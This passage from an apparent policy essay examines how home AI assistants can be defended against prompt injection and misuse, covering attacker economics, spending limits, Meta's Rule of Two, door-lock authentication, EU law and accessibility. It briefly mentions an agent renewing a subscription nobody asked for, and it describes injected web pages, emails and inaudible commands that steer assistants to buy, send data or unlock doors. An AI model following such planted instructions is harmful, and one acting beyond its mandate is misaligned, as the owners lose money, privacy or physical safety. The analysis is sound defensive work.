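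That is a saving for the defender, but Cantelli-Forti and colleagues have not yet measured what intruders lose. They infer the attacker's effort from measures such as time spent and commands entered, which is reasonable when a person is typing. If cheap software enters the commands, a wasted hour may cost the attacker only a few cents, so the argument weakens as attackers' labour gets cheaper. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues expect decoys to deter mass attackers, who have little to gain from any one target. A decoy can only delay an attacker who is determined to reach a particular target, and reveal their methods.

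### Whether attackers need to succeed only once

The slogan that defenders have to succeed every time while attackers need to succeed only once is right about an attack on one household with an irreversible result, such as a burglary. It is much less accurate for fraud, because the attacker needs many victims to recover the fixed cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraud group spends $5,000 preparing a web page that hijacks 100 assistants a day and earns $20 from each. The group makes $15,000 in profit if the assistants' maker takes ten days to notice the attack and send out a fix, but loses $3,000 if the maker takes one day. The first hundred victims still lose money, but the group has no reason to repeat the attack unless it can adapt the page cheaply.

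A fix can also stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. Majumdar and Chavan consider testers who find weaknesses at random. If there are 1,000 weaknesses and each repair fixes only one, testers need about 7,500 tests on average to find them all. If the weaknesses belong to ten families of equal size and one repair fixes a whole family, they need about 29. This holds only if the repair works on every member of the family and later updates don't undo it. New features also bring new weaknesses, so a defender may eventually fix every known attack and still always have more weaknesses to find.

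Central updates spread the cost of a fix over everybody who receives it. A fix that costs $1 million to develop comes to one cent each for 100 million users, but $200 each for the 5,000 owners of a small company's locks. AI can reduce the development cost and do some of the monitoring, as Anthropic's automated reviewer does, without the fatigue a person may feel after 50 requests. However, Bono points out that defenders who use AI to find their own weaknesses still have to fix them without breaking anything, which attackers don't have to do.

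### Who has a reason to pay

A company may not build a defence that is worth far more than it costs, because others bear most of the losses it would prevent. Suppose a $1 million update would prevent $3 million in losses. If customers bear 90% of those losses, the maker saves only $300,000 and has no financial reason to write the update, unless it fears bad publicity or a regulator. The maker would have to bear at least a third of the losses to recover the cost of the update.

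Makers have even less reason to protect old products, since the customer has already paid. Once its maker stops sending updates, an old smart speaker may stay exposed, as older keyless cars did.

The same problem may affect how the maker sets its detector. The maker quickly notices false alarms, because annoyed customers complain or buy another brand. Missed attacks may be rare and hard to recognise, and the loss may fall on someone else. A maker that considers only its own costs will therefore tend to make the detector too lenient. It may also prefer confirmation requests to better protection, because they cost it little and leave a record that the user agreed, as Marie's one-time password did in Manila.

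Bono argues that companies spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on shared warnings. A company's own defences work partly by sending attackers to its competitors, which does nothing for users as a whole. Shared warnings help everybody, including companies that contribute nothing, so each company has a reason to let the others pay. Bono bases this argument on the logic of his model and has not derived it for a market with many defenders. A very large company has a stronger incentive than most to fund warnings, because it can share them among its own products and keep much of the benefit.

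The victim may not be a customer. A guest or an abused partner can suffer serious harm through an assistant that somebody else bought, but can't punish the maker by buying another brand. If the buyer is the abuser, better protection for the partner may make the product less attractive to the buyer.

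## Deciding what an assistant may do

A maker can avoid paying for some defences by not letting the assistant take risky actions. For each action, the company that sells the home assistant can allow it without restriction, set a spending limit, ask for confirmation on another device, require strong authentication, or refuse. Confirmation shows that somebody holding the owner's phone agreed. Strong authentication, such as a fingerprint or face scan, also shows who agreed.

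The table gives one reasonable set of choices, based on the earlier ratings of attackers and harms.

| Action | Choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answering general questions | Free use | A wrong answer seldom does lasting harm |
| Reading messages aloud | Strong authentication; refusal for login codes | Nobody can undo a disclosure |
| Sending messages | Free use for saved contacts; otherwise confirmation on the phone | Fraud usually needs a new recipient |
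| Buying goods | A weekly spending limit; confirmation above it and for new sellers or addresses | Most losses are small and refundable |
| Unlocking the door | Off by default, then strong authentication every time | The harm can be severe and takes seconds |

### Questions and messages

Anyone should be able to ask the assistant about the weather, but some questions are about the household. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, subscribers with suitable cameras can ask "What happened in my home today?" and hear a summary. The people who manage the household can restrict searches of past video to recognised voices, or open them to everyone, including guests and children. A controlling partner could learn as much from that summary as from a message, so the company should give both the same protection.

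For private messages, Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests* tells HomePod owners to turn on two-factor authentication for their accounts and have the speaker learn their voices. Voice recognition alone is a weak check because voices can be cloned. Apple could let an unlocked phone authorise the speaker to read messages for the next hour, so the owner wouldn't need to give a fingerprint for each one. The speaker should still not read out login codes, because fraud groups want those most and the owner can easily check them on the phone.

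Sending a message to a saved contact is usually harmless, but the attack on Gemini through phone notifications could change a contact's number, so changing a number needs confirmation too. Because the same attack misused a spoken "yes", any confirmation should appear on the phone's screen and show the recipient and the full text. Emergency calls should not require confirmation, even though pranksters may misuse them, because someone who has fallen may be unable to reach a phone.

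### What a spending limit can stop

A thief who makes an assistant buy something usually has to resell it at a loss. Let L be the spending limit, s the share of the price that the thief keeps, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the marginal cost of an attempt. The attack loses money on average if p·s·L is less than c, so the limit has to be below

L = c / (p·s)

In an invented example, a fraudster spends $4 tailoring each attempt by hand, succeeds 5% of the time and resells the goods for half their price. The assistant's spending limit then has to be below $160 to make the fraud unprofitable. A second fraudster plants hidden instructions in a web page. Each visit by an assistant costs this fraudster a tenth of a cent, and the attack succeeds on one visit in 1,000.

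| Invented case | Expected gain per attempt | Marginal cost | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, one $200 purchase, no limit | $5.00 | $4.00 | +$1.00 |
| Tailored, $50 weekly limit | $1.25 | $4.00 | −$2.75 |
| Tailored, $50 limit per purchase, ten purchases | $12.50 | $4.00 | +$8.50 |
| Web page, $50 weekly limit | $0.025 | $0.001 | +$0.024 |
| Web page, $2 weekly limit | $0.001 | $0.001 | $0 |

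The weekly limit makes the tailored attack unprofitable, but a limit on each purchase does not, because the thief can make ten purchases. European payment rules address this by also limiting repeated payments. A bank may skip strong authentication for an online payment of up to €30, but only until such payments reach €100 in total or five in a row, depending on which limit the bank uses.

A $50 limit is far too high to protect against the web page. A million visits would produce 1,000 victims, charged $50,000 in total, and the fraudster would make $24,000 before the cost of preparing the page. A $2 limit would remove the profit but would be too low for most purchases. The company can do better by looking at all its customers together. If it froze payments to the seller after the first 20 victims, the fraudster's takings would fall from $25,000 to $500.

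A spending limit does not stop a stalker who wants to find his former partner or get into her home, because the assistant can read a message or open a door without spending anything. If he set up the account, he also controls the limit. Even an order within the limit can frighten her if it arrives at an address she had kept secret.

A payment within the limit may still be one the owner never wanted. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The seller and the amount are permitted, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. For a home user, a $9 monthly subscription would fit within a $50 weekly limit but cost $108 a year.

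### What products require before they buy

Amazon leaves much of the choice about voice purchasing to its customers. They can require a four-digit code for purchases (*Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*) or turn voice purchasing off (*Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*). They can also limit orders to recognised voices, but according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, this does not cover digital purchases, such as Kindle books, or payments through Amazon Pay.

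OpenAI has an agent that uses a browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the agent will ask for confirmation before making a payment or booking, or doing anything else that is hard to reverse. By default, the agent also asks before visiting a new website, and permission to visit does not count as permission to pay.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions in all three of its approval modes, including "Skip all approvals". The guide doesn't explain whether software outside the model enforces these prohibitions, or whether a successful prompt injection could override them.

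These differences may reflect how easily each company can undo a purchase, rather than a disagreement about the danger. Amazon runs the shop and can presumably cancel many of the orders Alexa places there, while a browser agent may be paying a seller its developer doesn't control. The home-assistant company could reasonably follow Amazon's approach for its own shop and stay closer to Anthropic's everywhere else.

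### The front door

In 2016, owners of August smart locks could unlock them through Siri but not through Alexa. August's chief executive told Fortune (2016) that Siri was more secure because it was tied to an individual. Amazon later added unlocking to Alexa. According to Amazon's developer instructions, last revised in September 2026, the feature stays off until the owner enables it in the Alexa app. Consumer Reports found that owners then had to speak a PIN each time they unlocked the door.

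Anyone nearby can overhear a spoken PIN, so the lock maker Schlage's (2023) advice to change it regularly is sensible. Schlage also told customers that Alexa routines, which run several actions from one phrase, could include unlocking. A maker that allows this should test whether a routine with a harmless-sounding name can open the door without the PIN. For cars, Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires developers to ask for a PIN or a one-time password before unlocking.

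Google went further and removed door unlocking from its Gemini phone app, which instead opens the Google Home app or links to it, according to Google's help pages. Google's home automations had a similar limit in January 2026, when they could arm a security system but not yet disarm it (Google, 2026).

Apple's position is harder to establish. An older iDownloadBlog report, *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication*, describes having to use a fingerprint, face scan or passcode on an iPhone or iPad. Apple's current HomePod guide lists asking whether the front door is locked, but not unlocking it. On a MacRumors forum, StumpyBloke reported that a HomePod opened the door while the phone was locked, but another poster who tried this had to continue on the phone. Two forum posts prove little, but they are a good reason to test a product before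 relying on its documentation.

The company should require a fingerprint or face scan on the phone before the assistant unlocks a door, because fixing a flaw quickly doesn't help someone whose door is already open. The assistant can lock the door without a scan, provided that people inside can always get out and every resident has another way in. Otherwise a partner could use the assistant to lock somebody out. A scan won't stop an abuser who owns the account, so all adult residents should be able to see who opened the door and remove a former resident's access.

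### Keeping one agent from doing everything

The rules so far treat each action separately, but an attacker can combine actions that are harmless on their own. For example, a stranger could email instructions that get an assistant to search its owner's messages and send back what it finds. Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta".

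Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy material.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance by asking a person to approve its actions. The last property is broader than Willison's version, which is about stealing data, because it also covers actions like making purchases and operating door locks.

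Meta's main example is an email agent that receives a message telling it to forward the user's inbox. The developer can stop the attack by letting the agent read only email from trusted senders, by keeping it away from real private data, or by letting it send only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. But an agent that reads only email from trusted senders misses the first email from a new customer, and one without access to the inbox can't summarise it. Checking drafts keeps both abilities but takes the user's time.

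Under the rule, once the home assistant has read a stranger's message in a session that includes private data, it should not send, buy or unlock anything without approval. Meta's examples involve text, but covert audio makes the microphone an untrustworthy source too. A door lock is a sensitive system, and opening it changes something, so unlocking by voice has all three properties even if the assistant has never read an email. On this reading, the rule always requires another check before a voice command unlocks the door.

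The Rule of Two resets with each new session, which is too lenient for an assistant that keeps memories between sessions. A malicious instruction saved as a memory on Monday could influence a purchase on Friday. OpenAI's enterprise guide lists such lasting influence among the failures to test for. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent false answers and that users may approve requests without reading them.

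OpenAI instead considers the most serious action an agent can complete before a person or another system has to make another decision. For the home assistant, that might be spending $50 on shopping or opening a door. OpenAI recommends enforcing limits as close as possible to the affected system, so the payment service should check the amount and the lock should check the authentication, because a deceived model can't waive those checks.

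Apple combines fixed rules with judgements about each request. Apple (2026) announced that its new Siri can search a user's messages, emails and photos and act across apps. In a developer-forum answer, *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, Apple explains that the system uses "dynamic risk evaluation" to decide when to ask for confirmation or an unlocked device, though developers can also set these requirements themselves. Judging each request should interrupt people less than a fixed rule would, but it is harder for outsiders to predict and test.

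Neither Meta nor OpenAI measures how much less useful its rules make an assistant, but OpenAI's own products give some indication. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting that tightly restricts contact with outside systems but lets administrators make exceptions, because some important work depends on apps. According to the July 2026 version of the cloud browser's help page, which OpenAI has since rewritten, a task would stop if a website required a login or payment. That rule prevented a good deal of harm, but it also blocked most of what people do online. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI added logins on 25 August. The user types the password into a form that the model cannot see, but the agent stays signed in for later tasks.

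### When to reopen the threat model

When a threat model is first written, OpenAI's guide recommends recording what should trigger another review. The earlier cases suggest four such events, each of which removes a particular reason for leaving an attack out of the threat model.

| Event | Reason it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A ready-made tool goes on sale | "It takes an expert" | Prompt-injection tools advertised from $150 a month |
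| The attack no longer needs someone nearby | "It reaches one home at a time" | Inaudible commands through the victim's own speaker, 2023 |
| Somebody confirms a first crime | "Nobody can profit from it" | The Grok wallet theft, May 2026 |
| The assistant gains a permission | "There is nothing worth taking" | Logins in ChatGPT's cloud browser, August 2026 |

An event should start a review without deciding its result. For example, the advertised injection tools may not work, and the company might reasonably change nothing. The first confirmed crime is the strongest evidence, but it comes last, so a company that waits for it will act only after a customer has been harmed. For covert audio, that confirmation may never come, because victims would have trouble recognising the attack.

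The company controls only one of these events, a new permission, so it can finish that review before release. But permissions can also grow without an announcement. When an owner connects Google Home to the Gemini app, Gemini gets access to the homes and devices on that account, including any added later. An update may also let a read-only connection change data, and OpenAI advises blocking the new ability until its owner has reviewed it. Adding a lock to the home assistant should therefore require a new decision, even if the owner connected the lights years ago.

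### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires some of this reviewing. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also inform affected users and send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. These reporting duties cover products already on the market.

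From December 2027, a new product must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, in line with the manufacturer's risk assessment. The manufacturer must provide free security updates and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

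Home virtual assistants belong to the first class of "important" products. Their makers need an outside assessment unless they fully apply a recognised European standard, in which case they can assess their own compliance. The ETSI draft for virtual assistants could therefore save a small company a lot of money if the final version is recognised in time.

Google's staff expect no permanent solution to prompt injection, so it isn't obvious how an assistant can have no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Presumably a maker would have to argue that the assistant's permissions keep a successful injection from doing serious harm, so the choices in the first table would be part of the maker's legal case.

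Products sold before December 2027 are exempt from most of the new duties unless the maker substantially modifies them afterwards. An update that lets an old speaker control a door lock might count as such a modification, because it could change the purpose and risks that the maker originally assessed.

The law's definition of active exploitation, like some threat models, overlooks attackers who own the system. It requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited a vulnerability without the system owner's permission. The law may therefore not require a report when someone uses a speaker they own to watch their partner. It also doesn't require one when researchers demonstrate an attack on their own devices in a laboratory.

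### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

Payment law, not the Cyber Resilience Act, mainly determines who refunds a customer whose assistant bought the wrong thing. Legislators wrote that law for people using cards and passwords.

In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. Use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder did not benefit. A cardholder who told an AI assistant to shop has given it some authority, so the bank might argue that a purchase caused by a prompt injection was authorised. The cardholder could reply that this authority never covered following a criminal's instructions.

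Debit cards are riskier because, under official guidance on the American rules, a consumer who gives someone, such as a relative, a card and permission to use it is fully liable if that person goes beyond the permission. This liability lasts until the consumer tells the bank to stop allowing that person's transactions. The guidance was written with people in mind, and it is uncertain how far it would apply to software.

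European law puts more of the burden on the payment provider, which generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the customer denies having approved the payment, a record that someone used the card or app correctly does not necessarily prove that the customer did approve it. But a customer who was grossly negligent can bear the whole loss, and a bank might argue that switching off every confirmation was grossly negligent.

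Mistakes that involve no criminal are even harder to classify. AARP recounts that Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a newspaper columnist. No thief was involved, and he presumably got the eggs, so he benefited from the purchase. His best hope would be a refund from the shop or OpenAI.

From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software as a product and can make manufacturers pay for injury or damaged property. They do not cover purely financial losses, such as an unwanted order. The home-assistant company could fill this gap by promising to refund unwanted orders within the weekly limit. The promise would cost little if the limit works and would give the company a reason to notice any failures.

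### Accepting some risk

Strict rules also inconvenience legitimate users. In August 2025, the user ElPell asked in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN* why Gemini on a watch would no longer open the garage. A Google community specialist explained that Gemini blocks such actions and suggested using the phone app or going back to the older Google Assistant, but households that adopt the newer Gemini for Home can't go back.

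The lock maker Nuki tells customers that since the change to Gemini, Google Home no longer supports locking or unlocking their doors by voice. Losing voice locking reduces security, because a person who is already in bed and cannot easily get up may now leave the door unlocked all night.

Having to confirm a request on a phone is a small nuisance for many owners, but it can block the request entirely for somebody who cannot use their hands. That person may have to rely on an unlocked door, a key under a flowerpot or copies held by several carers, all of which are easier to exploit than a voice command with a PIN. Phone-based keys, such as the Google Wallet home keys that Keverenge (2026) reported in November in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers, and Nest camera*, don't help a person who can't hold the phone. Voice recognition can also fail people whose speech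 is impaired or changes with illness.

Even an average household with no disabled members may reasonably decline some protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family unlocks the door by voice four times a day and authentication takes 15 seconds each time. That adds up to about six hours a year, worth $61 at $10 an hour. If a burglary costs $5,000, authentication saves money only if it lowers the yearly chance of a burglary by more than 1.2 percentage points. No documented burglary has used inaudible commands, so the risk from them can't justify authentication, though the risk from commands shouted through the letterbox might.

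The calculation leaves out violence, so the company should keep authentication as the default and let residents choose a weaker check once they know the risk. A disabled resident might choose a spoken PIN that locks after three wrong attempts, works only when the resident is at home and notifies a trusted relative after each use. A wearable button or a switch on a wheelchair could confirm the request without a phone. Amazon's *Safety Information for Using Smart Home Devices with Alexa* suggests turning off the microphones when nobody wants Alexa to respond, for example when the owner is away. This is free, but some people would need a way to do it without pressing a button.

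The resident who faces the risk should make this choice, and that resident may not be the account owner. Some disabled people depend on a partner or carer who also controls the devices in their home. The company could ask each adult resident separately, in private where possible, and let any of them restore the stricter setting.
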